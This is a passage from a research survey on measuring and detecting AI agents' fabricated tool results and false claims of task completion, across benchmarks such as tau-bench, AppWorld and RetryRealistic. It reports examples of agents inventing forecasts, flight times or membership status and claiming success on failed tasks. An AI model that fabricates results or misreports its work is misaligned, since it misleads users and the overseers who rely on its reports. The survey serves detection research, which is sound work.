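More logging would have resolved some of those claims, but claims can also be undecidable for other reasons. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts an agent's claim to have verified its work as supported only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the code. Reviewers reached a decision on 250 of 252 runs. In the other two, both attempts at the same documentation task, a check for broken links had reported a failure. One link was broken on purpose, and the output did not show whether this was the expected failure. *Agent-as-a-Verifier*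 (2026), an automated system that turns an agent's claims into checks and runs them, lists such unresolved items alongside its verdict.

### Gurram's validator

Gurram's *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the benchmark that swaps an argument in an agent's first call, applies a check of this kind to a collection of 33,583 traces. The agents look up weather, manage calendars and handle patient records with simulated tools. A validator then scores each trace without using a language model. It has four components, which check:

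- whether the agent executed the right tools;
- whether it used the right arguments;
- whether the calls fitted each tool's schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts;
- whether the answer agrees with what the correct call returns.

The simulated tools always return the same output for the same call. This let Gurram replay 10,396 observations, and it lets the validator check answers against the output of the correct call instead of a written reference answer. The tasks follow templates, so the validator can extract a city or a date with simple patterns and doesn't need a model. It could not parse a free-form report on a week of coding.

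Each trace receives one outcome code: correct, fabricated, refused, incomplete, schema error, wrong parameters or wrong answer values. A trace that fails several checks gets only the highest-ranking code, and wrong parameters ranks above wrong answer values. Among 286 tasks that an agent completed correctly without the swapped argument and failed with it, the validator coded 157 as wrong parameters and only 9 as wrong answer values, but 135 of those 157 also gave an answer that the correct output did not support. Anyone reusing the data should therefore take the result of each check as well as the final code.

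The answer check also doesn't test for fabrication. In 152 of the 157 cases, the agent had written the right argument and the harness ran a different one. An agent that asked about London, received the weather for Manchester and reported it accurately would fail the check, although its report matches the log. The fabricated code is closer to the sense of fabrication used here, but it is narrow. Gurram defines a fabricated trace as one that received no tool output, which excludes an agent that makes a call and then misreports the output.

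Even with these limits, the validator changed the experiment's results. It measured a rise in the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs when the argument was swapped. A majority vote of three LLM judges on the same pairs showed a rise of only 2.5 percentage points, because the judges marked most answers wrong in both conditions. A rule that looks for words from the reference answer showed a fall of 3.2 points, and it could not detect the error because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference.

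### When annotators agree and are wrong

Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's traces as correct or incorrect. The validator agreed moderately with their majority verdict, with a kappa of 0.53. An adjudicator checked the 18 disputed cases against the output of the correct call and sided with the validator in 16, so treating the human labels as ground truth would understate the validator's accuracy.

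The annotators had compared each answer with a written reference that described the task but did not contain the answer. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Dubai on a certain date, and the agent replies that it will be 34°C without calling a tool. If the reference specifies only that the agent should give the weather for Dubai on that date, annotators can check the city and date but can't tell that the temperature is invented. They may all accept the reply, which would produce high agreement. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that arises because all the annotators lack the same evidence. They needed to see the tool output, and adding more annotators would not have helped.

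This also affects how to interpret the scores of LLM judges. Gurram ran four OpenAI judges with different prompts, and kappa with the human majority ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 configurations. Changing only the prompt moved a single judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. The best configuration agreed with the annotators more closely than the validator did, but that doesn't show that it labels more accurately, since it may have reproduced the annotators' mistakes. Its prompt was also written after Gurram had looked at the sample.

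The adjudication also has weaknesses. The single adjudicator worked from the same reference outputs as the validator, and so would tend to agree with it wherever those outputs were wrong. Nobody re-examined the cases where the validator and annotators agreed, so any errors they share remain. The result is good evidence that the human labels were unreliable on this task, but it doesn't measure the validator's accuracy.

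### Errors in the reference answers

The benchmark's stored specifications also contained errors, contradicting the user's query in 360 (38%) of the 945 tasks that the validator could verify. In those tasks, an agent that did what the user asked would have failed a comparison with the specification, and its accurate report of the outcome could have looked false.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review full traces from four families of tool-use benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with 92 of 496 official labels. Faulty references account for only some of these disagreements. Others come from over-strict comparisons and mistakes by LLM judges. In one τ²-bench task, a user asks an agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two that remain cost $402 and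 $306, so the agent answers $708. The evaluator checks for $1,628, which includes flights the user had asked to cancel, and fails the run even though the database and all five expected actions are correct.

A check against the log would have avoided this error, because both prices are in the tool outputs and step 5 permits the sum. But a log check that relies on a stored "correct call" repeats any mistake in that call, so the stored call should be compared with the user's request before use. This takes time. The experts in the study by Vaghasiya and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on each trace.

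### Fabrication rates and the dropped calls

Gurram counted a trace as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its final answer claimed an action or result that would have needed a tool. Refusals, empty answers, placeholders and statements of intent did not count. The table gives the fabrication rates for the 13 models under this rule and according to an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on runs in which the harness was set to swap an argument.

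| Model | Runs | Runs with no tool call | Fabricated (rule) | Fabricated (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 81 | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 12 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 6 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
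| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 126 | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 78 | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 60 | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The swapped argument cannot have caused fabrications in runs with no tool call, because there was no call to change. The rule's rates are lower bounds. The judge agreed with 96.4% of the rule's flags, but the rule missed about a third of the traces the judge flagged. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed closely with the first (kappa 0.92). Gurram still treats the judges' rates as provisional until people have labelled the traces, which is sensible given the annotators' own level of agreement.

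The less often a model called tools, the more it fabricated. This is partly because the rule can flag a run only if the agent received no tool output. The nine proprietary models (the first nine in the table) produced 469 traces without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text, before the harness could respond. Gurram's harness looks for a final answer first and ends the run when it finds one, so it ignored the request and returned the answer.

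Gurram's harness had no stop sequence, which many harnesses of this type use to pause the model after a request so that the tool can run. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for function calls. A harness could also reject any final answer that follows a request it hasn't yet run. Gurram expects that measures like these would remove much of the fabrication in the table, and describes the rates as properties of the models in this harness rather than of the models in general.

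### Whether a dropped call is the model's fabrication

In the Dubai example, the model might write a request for the forecast and immediately follow it with the answer "34°C". It wrote the temperature before the tool could return any output, so the number would not be an observation even if the request had been executed afterwards. The user receives a figure that no tool returned, presented as a forecast. This is a fabrication because the definition used here does not depend on how a sentence was produced.

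The argument against blaming the model is that the harness determined whether anyone would see the invented figure. With a stop sequence, the model would have paused at the request, received the real forecast and had the chance to report it. If the model adds "I checked the forecast", that claim is more excusable than the invented temperature, because the model did request the forecast and nothing in its input showed that the harness had dropped the request.

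Models responded differently when the harness dropped a tool call, so the harness does not fully explain the fabrications. The LLM judge found a fabrication in 28 of GPT-4.1-mini's 30 runs without a tool call, but in 29 of GPT-4o-mini's 120. Across all 469 proprietary traces, it found fabrications in 272 (58%). In most of the others, the model wrote something like a placeholder or a refusal instead of the result.

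When the model requests a tool call, the harness drops it, and the model invents a result, the most useful label marks the run as containing a fabrication and records the dropped request in a separate field. Estimates of how often users of this particular system receive invented results should include these runs. Comparisons between models and tests of detectors for a different harness should report them separately, since a detector could score well on them merely by checking whether the transcript contains any tool output.

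### How much weight the study can bear

Gurram's paper is a single-author preprint. The tools are simulated, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Gurram developed the validator's patterns partly on the same data it scores. The harness also withheld the tools' parameter schemas from the models, which led to many malformed calls. In a re-run with the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without a swapped argument rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

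A small pilot suggests that simulation was not the main cause of the fabrications. Four OpenAI models each ran 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. That difference, including its uncertainty, is within the equivalence margin of ten percentage points that Gurram set in advance. For GPT-4.1 alone, the rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools, but the uncertainty extends past the margin, so the pilot does not show that the two conditions are equivalent for that model. The pilot used different tasks from the main study.

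The paper's history is another reason for caution. For its first version, *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents*, one annotator labeled all 100 traces and a second labeled seven of them. That version reported that a wrong argument led to a wrong answer with a probability of about 0.62, and that a model's ability to reject bad arguments was unrelated to its ability to recover from them. Gurram withdrew both claims after reading the scoring code. One of the rates behind them equaled 1 by construction, and the measure of rejection mostly recorded whether the agent had called a tool. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 95% on rejecting wrong arguments because it made almost no calls for the harness to corrupt, but it still reported results in about half of its verifiable runs.

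## Checking completion claims against the final state

When an airline agent tells a customer that it has cancelled a reservation and refunded $686, the log shows whether the agent made those calls, but the customer mainly wants to know whether the refund exists. Advani's study of false success builds its dataset from two benchmarks that grade the final state, τ²-bench and AppWorld, by selecting the failed runs in which the agent said the task was done. The labels need more care than this simple rule suggests.

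### Labels from the closing message

Advani collected 9,876 τ²-bench runs from the public leaderboard. In these runs, eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, served simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The benchmark gave full reward to 8,146 runs and failed the other 1,730.

He then applied two sets of word patterns to the last message of each failed run. One set matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". The other matches admissions and handoffs, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" or "shall I proceed". He counted 616 runs that matched only the first set as false successes, 753 that matched only the second as honest failures, and 361 that matched both or neither as ambiguous.

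The hand check of 200 runs, which found 91.5% agreement, left out the ambiguous class. Annotators labeled each run before seeing its automatic label.

### Labels from a status field

AppWorld agents finish a task by sending a message to a "supervisor" app with a status of success or fail. Advani uses this status to label runs that fail AppWorld's tests, so nobody has to interpret the agent's prose. A failed run is a false success if the agent reported "success" and an honest failure if it reported "fail".

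The runs come from four model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. Each family ran in four agent designs, and most of the runs did not reach the final dataset. Advani's counts imply these steps:

| Step | Runs removed | Runs left |
|---|---|---|
| All published runs | – | 8,190 |
| Drop two agent designs that never report failure | 4,680 | 3,510 |
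| Drop runs that ended without a status | 1,042 | 2,468 |
| Drop runs that claimed success and passed the tests | 589 | 1,879 |

The remaining 1,879 runs are 1,425 false successes and 454 honest failures.

Agents in the two excluded designs write "success" whenever they finish, so their status doesn't show how they assess their own work. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of self-assessment, but less so for estimating how often a user receives a false report, because these agents wrote "success" 2,602 times and a user would have had no way to know that the status was automatic. The third exclusion, of runs that claimed success and passed, matters most for what the AppWorld results can show.

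### Whether a failed task makes the claim false

Advani defines a false success as a claim to have completed an action that, according to the tool calls and the reward, did not occur. However, the τ²-bench labelling procedure does not use the tool calls. It uses the reward, which covers the whole task, and the wording of the closing message, which may describe only part of it.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel one reservation and move another to 24 May. The agent cancels the first, moves the second to the wrong day, and ends with "Your cancellation has been processed." The run fails and the message matches the first set of patterns, so the procedure labels it a false success, even though the message is true.

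The hand check doesn't establish how often this happens. According to Advani's Appendix B, annotators saw the full run and classified its "closing behavior", but the instructions did not ask them to find the claimed action in the log or the database. The disagreements Advani describes are also mostly about wording, such as a message that mixes a claim with a hedge or a leftover "I cannot" before a successful action. The 91.5% agreement is therefore good evidence that the patterns recognise a confident closing message, but it provides little evidence about whether the refund exists.

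The patterns are also rather loose. As printed, they match any text containing "have been", so "No changes have been made to your booking" would count as a claim of completion. Such cases are probably uncommon, since annotators confirmed 92 of the 100 false successes they checked.

A second problem is that the reward can be wrong or can depend on something other than the claimed action. In the τ²-bench run that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe, the agent cancelled both reservations and failed only because the evaluator expected the wrong total. If that agent's closing message said that the reservations "have been cancelled", Advani's procedure would label it a false success. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark built on the same family of tasks, repaired invalid tasks from the original: 6 of 50 in airline, 12 of 114 in retail and none of 114 in telecom. Invalid tasks can fail agents that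 did the right thing, so their runs are concentrated among the failures, and Advani's patterns label only failed runs.

A labeller can fix much of this by checking each action named in the closing message against the log and the database. A run would then count as a false completion claim only if the specific thing claimed is missing.

### Errors in the checkers

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how often benchmarks fail runs that deserved to pass. It reviews 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, all by agents that operate websites and desktop software through the screen.

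| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | Real failures | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. WebArena marked a run as failed even though the agent had correctly listed the five of the top ten posts that recommended a single book. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

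The interval covers only sampling error, not disagreement among the reviewers. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models differed. On those 104 runs, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. With screenshots, the two models found 14 and 10 cases of rejected correct work, but without them they found only 8 and 6.

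These errors do more damage to a false-success dataset than their overall rate suggests, because an agent that finished its task will normally say so. Almost every correct run that a checker rejects will therefore enter the false-success class. For example, 100 runs marked as failed might include 11 that were in fact correct, the rate in Dong and colleagues' sample, and 36 labeled as false successes, the rate in Advani's. If the agents in all 11 correct runs reported success, 11 of the 36 labels (31%) would be wrong. The two rates come from different benchmarks, so 31% is not an estimate for Advani's data, but wrong labels will be concentrated in the same way wherever someone selects failures in which the agent confidently reported success. Broken tasks are less harmful here, because an agent that claims to have read the battery level of a machine with no battery has still made a false claim.

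Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit cannot measure how often checkers pass bad work. Abrich looked for that error by editing correct runs, both in 39 WorkArena browser tasks and in AppWorld. Live websites rarely offer everything his method requires: start states that the tester can reset, a reference solution that passes, and a way to inspect the relevant effect without using the checker.

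### Fabrications in runs that passed

An agent can also reach the right final state and misreport what it saw on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench. GPT-5 then judged every run on whether the agent:

- followed the company's policy;
- described the policy correctly;
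- did what it claimed to have done;
- reported data as the tools returned it;
- respected the customer's wishes;
- answered the customer's questions.

They call a rewarded run that fails any of these a "corrupt success". Between 27% and 78% of rewarded runs were corrupt successes, depending on the model and the domain.

That range is not a fabrication rate. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and counted 178 violations. About a third were misreported data (37) or mismatches between what the agent claimed and what it did (22). The rest were mostly breaches or misstatements of policy, such as offering compensation to a customer who doesn't qualify.

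The clearest fabrications are easy to verify from the log. Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that a flight left at 5:00 PM when the tool had returned 23:00. Mistral-Large-3 offered flight "HAT385" to a customer for an extra $20 without having searched for any flight. In a third run, after a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member, GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed the customer as "regular", but still wrote "Gold member" in the summary it passed to a human colleague. All three runs earned full reward. A labeller who checked only the messages to the customer would miss the third fabrication, because it is in the argument of a tool call.

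Some mismatches between claims and actions are not fabrications. In one run, GPT-5 correctly refused to change a ticket and offered to sell a new one. The simulated customer accepted in a message that also contained the marker that ends the conversation. The agent therefore never had a turn in which to make the booking, and it never claimed to have made it. Cao and colleagues blame the simulator for this case and trace 4 of Mistral-Large-3's 14 mismatches to the same kind of ending.

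If GPT-5 had made the booking, it would have lost its reward. The task's written assertions only forbid cancelling or changing the original reservation, but the database check fails any run that writes anything to the database. An agent that booked the flight and truthfully reported it would therefore have been in the failed group, with a closing message full of completion words.

Dataset builders usually use rewarded runs as their honest examples, but these runs can contain fabrications, such as an invented departure time. Advani treats all 8,146 as true successes, which is reasonable if the only question is whether the task got done. A fabrication detector trained on them as honest examples would learn to accept such inventions as normal, so dataset builders need to check rewarded runs against the log as well.

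### Labelling and detecting from the same text

Advani trained three text classifiers to separate false successes from true ones. Two use the words and word pairs in a run, with rare ones counting for more. One of these is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature, and the other combines many small decision trees. The third is DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the task.

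A classifier might simply rediscover the word patterns, because they selected the false successes by their closing messages and the classifiers read those same messages. True successes also tend to contain "has been" and "successfully", which limits this problem, but the patterns never filtered the true successes. An agent that rightly refuses a cancellation earns full reward and may close with "I cannot", a phrase that the patterns exclude from every false success. A classifier can therefore give the refusal a low score without learning anything about whether completion claims are true. The 30 most important features in the decision-tree model include "has been", "successfully", "i cannot" and "to a human", which is consistent with this problem.

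Advani offers three controls. In the first, he removed those 30 features and retrained, and AUROC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. The small drop offers limited reassurance because neighbouring words carry the same information. A model retrained without "has been" may still have "reservation has" and "been updated" as features.

The second control trains the classifier on everything except the closing message and reaches 0.924, against 0.934 for the closing message alone. The classifier therefore doesn't need the text that the patterns search. But the earlier messages may contain similar phrases, and they also reveal which task the agent was working on. If the training data includes other runs of that task, the classifier can learn that the task usually goes wrong. Repeating this control on unseen tasks would have distinguished between these two explanations.

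The third control is AppWorld, where the labels come from the status field and the classifier sees only the sequence of API calls, such as `GET_amazon_cart`, so labels and features share no text. But Advani's AppWorld dataset contains no true successes. The test sets for the four held-out models total 1,879 runs, which is exactly the number of false successes plus honest failures. The classifier therefore separated failed runs in which the agent claimed success from failed runs in which it admitted failure, a distinction that can be read directly from the status field. The AUROC of 0.95 on unseen tasks means that an agent's calls predict what it will report, but not whether they can be used to tell a false report of success from a true one.

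A more direct control would be to apply the completion patterns to the rewarded τ²-bench runs too, and keep only those in which the agent claims completion. Both classes would then contain the same kind of closing message.

### What each split rules out

A test score depends on what the training and test runs have in common. Advani divided the τ²-bench runs in four ways:

| Test runs | Logistic regression | Decision trees | DeBERTa | What a high score would rule out |
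|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 | Memorising individual runs |
| Unseen models | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 | Recognising the tested model's style |
| Unseen tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 | Remembering which tasks go wrong |
| Unseen domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 | Relying on one domain's vocabulary |

A random split puts the same tasks and models in both the training and test sets. The decision trees lose more than 0.1 AUROC when tested on new tasks, so a good part of the 0.94 came from training on the same tasks.

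The 0.91 on unseen models is not a reliable estimate of general performance, because those test runs still use tasks from the training data. Similarly, the unseen-task split tests on models from the training data. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, so a classifier that recognises a model's style can use it as a clue. No split holds out both models and tasks, although deployed detectors usually face new models working on new tasks. The score in that setting will probably be somewhat below 0.83.

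Changing the domain lowers scores the most. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse, reach an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70. Advani also tried telecom, but it has only 15 false successes, too few for a reliable score. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the logistic regression's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83 but lowered the decision trees' from 0.66 to 0.54. The added examples may share tasks with the test runs, so some of the improvement could again come from familiarity with those tasks. Older training data also lowers scores. A classifier trained on τ-bench runs from 2024, by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.73 on the newer runs.

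None of these splits rules out a cue that exists in every domain and model, such as the length of the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that failing runs are longer and that much of the reported performance of failure detectors comes from such regularities. In their experiments, a model's internal states still beat transcript length and text similarity on an agent benchmark. A length baseline is easy to compute, and a detector's score is hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind.

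In one of his smaller tests, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success. The rewritten runs are false successes by his own definition, because the task failed and the message says it succeeded. The decision-tree model should have flagged all 50, but it missed 40. Advani presents the 10 it flagged as a sign that rewriting can mislead the model, although those 10 were classified correctly.

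### Why the LLM judges did badly on τ²-bench

Advani gave five LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones and asked whether the agent had completed the task in each. He varied the prompt by removing the closing message, removing all of the agent's prose, adding a checklist, or asking the judge to go through the run turn by turn.

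Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge under every prompt. Its AUROC was 0.576 on the full transcript and 0.640 without the closing message, the highest of any configuration. Giving it the full transcript plus the benchmark's full task specification, including the list of expected actions, produced 0.632. Advani puts the ceiling at 0.65. With about 200 runs, an AUROC near 0.6 is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, so that ceiling is imprecise, but these judges were clearly poor at the task.

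Advani argues that confident closing language misleads the judges. Sonnet 4.5 improved when it couldn't see the closing message, which fits this explanation, but DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. He also compared false successes with honest failures and found AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning that the judges were more confident of failure when the agent admitted it. He describes this as a negative correlation with the truth, but both groups had failed, so there was no true difference in completion to correlate with. The result does support the narrower point that honest failures are easier to recognise than false successes.

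Two other causes may have lowered the scores. First, a judge lost points for accepting any correct run that the benchmark had marked as failed. Second, the only transcript format the paper describes cuts tool results to 300 characters. If the judges received that format, they may have lacked the evidence they needed. Ma and colleagues found that judges often reject correct values when the source is missing from a shortened input, and judges could plausibly accept incorrect values for the same reason.

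Cao and colleagues' results look much better for LLM judges. Their hand review confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of the airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged. But the tasks differ. A judge can quote both a claimed departure time of 5:00 PM and the tool output in the same transcript that contradicts it, whereas it often can't tell from the conversation whether a reservation ended up in the state that τ²-bench expects. Cao and colleagues also gave their judge the task's reference information, and the runs it judged included GPT-5's own. They measured mainly whether its flags were correct, so the number of corrupt successes it missed is unknown.

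### Why 0.54 on AppWorld says little

Advani reports that the judges also failed on AppWorld, where their best AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.95 for the classifier. The judges again had to say whether the agent completed its task, on a test set of 100 false successes and 100 honest failures.

None of the 200 runs completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer "not completed" with full confidence every time. Every run would then receive the same score, and the AUROC would be 0.5. GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.54 could therefore come from an excellent judge or from one that can't tell whether a task was completed. The same applies to Sonnet 4.5, whose AUROC fell from 0.37 to 0.27 as the prompt became more informative. An AUROC that low means the judge ranked honest failures as more certain to have failed than the other runs, but it doesn't show that the judge mistook either kind of run for a success.

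The comparison with the classifier fails for the same reason. Advani trained the classifier to predict which of two reports the agent would write, while the judges answered a question about the task. He could have tested both properly by comparing the false successes with the 589 runs that claimed success and passed the tests. A judge or classifier would then score well only by telling true claims from false ones.

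### Judges that can inspect the environment

A judge that reads only a transcript has to infer the final state. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives judges tools to inspect it directly. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs in three areas: web research, file systems and databases, and office software. For the last two areas, the researchers replay the agent's actions to rebuild the environment as the agent left it. The judge can then list files, query tables or open the finished document before giving a verdict.

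Shi and colleagues took more care than usual with the labels. For files, databases and office software, scripts assigned initial labels, which people corrected by hand. Successful runs tend to be shorter in the office tasks, so they included long successes and short failures to keep length from predicting success. The weakest labels, for 27 broad web searches, come from a majority vote of six language models.

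The results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. With tools, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 and 25 points, which makes sense because a list of clicks gives little idea of what a slide looks like.

For databases, where a judge could confirm with a query whether the task was done, tools added only 1.8 and 6.4 points. Shi and colleagues don't explain this. Access to tools is evidently not enough, because the judge also has to work out what to query and what the answer should be. Allowing more rounds of interaction helped in the areas they tested. More reasoning effort did not help consistently, and GPT-5-mini did best at the medium setting.

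F1 also makes weak judges look better than they are on this kind of data. When half the runs are successes, a judge that calls every run a success has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7. The file and database runs are roughly balanced between successes and failures. If success is the positive class, as the 1 and 0 labels suggest, GPT-5-mini's F1 of 67.3 on databases with tools is barely higher than it would get by accepting every run.

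A stronger model can make up for much of the lack of tool access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, above GPT-5-mini with tools and a little below DeepSeek-V3.2. Because of cost, Shi and colleagues compared scores with and without tools only for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so their results don't show how much Gemini 3 Pro would gain from tools.

*AJ-Bench* also grades whether the task succeeded, regardless of what the agent claimed. To test whether a judge can detect false completion claims, one would keep only the runs in which the agent claimed success, check by hand whether the specific action claimed was taken, and compare the same judge's results with and without access to the final state.

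## Provoking fabrications by making tools fail

Advani's dataset could contain only failures that had already happened in published runs. A dataset builder who needs more fabrications, or needs to know exactly where to look for them, can cause failures deliberately by breaking one of the agent's tools. This is a form of fault injection, a technique engineers have long used to test computer systems by breaking one component and observing how the rest responds.

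### Breaking a chosen call

The builder writes a task with a known answer, such as the total revenue in a sales file, and chooses a call the agent will need to make, such as reading that file. Software between the agent and the tool changes the result of this call, perhaps to an error message, an empty result or half the rows. The agent then continues on its own and writes a report, which the builder grades. Gurram's swapped arguments work similarly, but they alter the call instead of its result.

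The model under study writes all of these reports, so nobody has to invent a fabrication and attribute it to the model. The dataset builder also knows the true answer and the exact output the agent received.

Models also fabricate more often when tools fail than when they work. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models working tools that returned surprising values. The models called the tool and then added invented data in only 0.13% to 2.42% of the tasks that needed a tool. At the lower rate, a dataset builder would find about one example in 750 tasks. The main fault-injection studies report overall fabrication rates between 14% and 57%, although they define fabrication more broadly.

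Tool faults that look like successes also occur outside tests. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited scientific tools in the ToolUniverse collection and confirmed cases in which a call appeared to succeed but returned too little information for the intended conclusion. It gives examples but does not estimate how common such cases are.

### RetryRealistic

Kaynar and colleagues built a test bed called RetryRealistic, which gives agents eight tools. Agents can use them to read and write real files, whose permissions the operating system enforces, query real databases, send requests to a local web server with fixed responses, and run a limited set of shell commands. The 30 tasks require a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task. Each has a ground-truth answer and a second route to the data in case the first fails.

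Each task specifies a tool and, optionally, part of an argument, and the first matching call triggers the fault. There are nine types of fault. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, a retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six faults persist, so the agent has to find the data elsewhere or report that it is unavailable.

Four agents (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) attempted each task three times under every compatible fault. This produced 2,100 faulted runs, alongside 360 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the truth and labeled the run correct if the agent gave the right result, fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values, and an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable, stated no result or gave no answer.

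Agents answered correctly in 45.6% of the faulted runs, fabricated in 17.3% and failed honestly in 37.1%. DeepSeek fabricated least, at 5.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B most, at 25.9%. Claude Haiku found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often. The table gives the results by fault. Its last column, calculated from the others, shows how often an agent that missed the right answer asserted a wrong or unsupported one.

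| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, among runs that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
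| Command exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Partial data stands out in both columns. Kaynar and colleagues contrast it with denied permission, which they say leads to honest failure. Most denied-permission runs do end that way, but their 15.3% fabrication rate is still the third highest of the nine. Honest failures are so common under denied permission because agents hardly ever found the right answer, partly because the test bed stops them from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek's share of correct answers under this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%.

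The outcomes need some care before anyone reuses them as fabrication labels. A run counts as fabricated if the agent asserts a wrong value, even if it found the data by another route and only made an arithmetic mistake. The outcome tables cover only the faulted runs, so they don't show how often the same agents give wrong answers when nothing fails. The honest failure class is also broad. It includes reports that say only that the agent saved its results to a file, and a labeller would have to look for the file before calling such a report honest.

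### Changing only the returned content

Not every fault works with every task, so comparing fault types also means comparing somewhat different tasks and tools. To isolate the effect of the returned content, Kaynar and colleagues varied what the targeted call returned in 27 tasks, while keeping the call itself and the persistence of the fault fixed.

| Returned content | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
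|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, presented as a normal result | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is the study's best evidence that misleading content causes fabrication. However, the share of honest failures barely changed. Agents that received a denial were more often correct, presumably because the message led them to look for the data elsewhere. The effect also varied between models. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

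Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts damaged data as valid when it first sees it and bases its answer on that data. In 554 of the 609 runs in which a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. They also report that agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, against 20.7% for agents that retried once or never. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts retries only of calls that visibly failed. A truncated result doesn't visibly fail, so the runs most prone to fabrication are automatically placed in the low-retry group.

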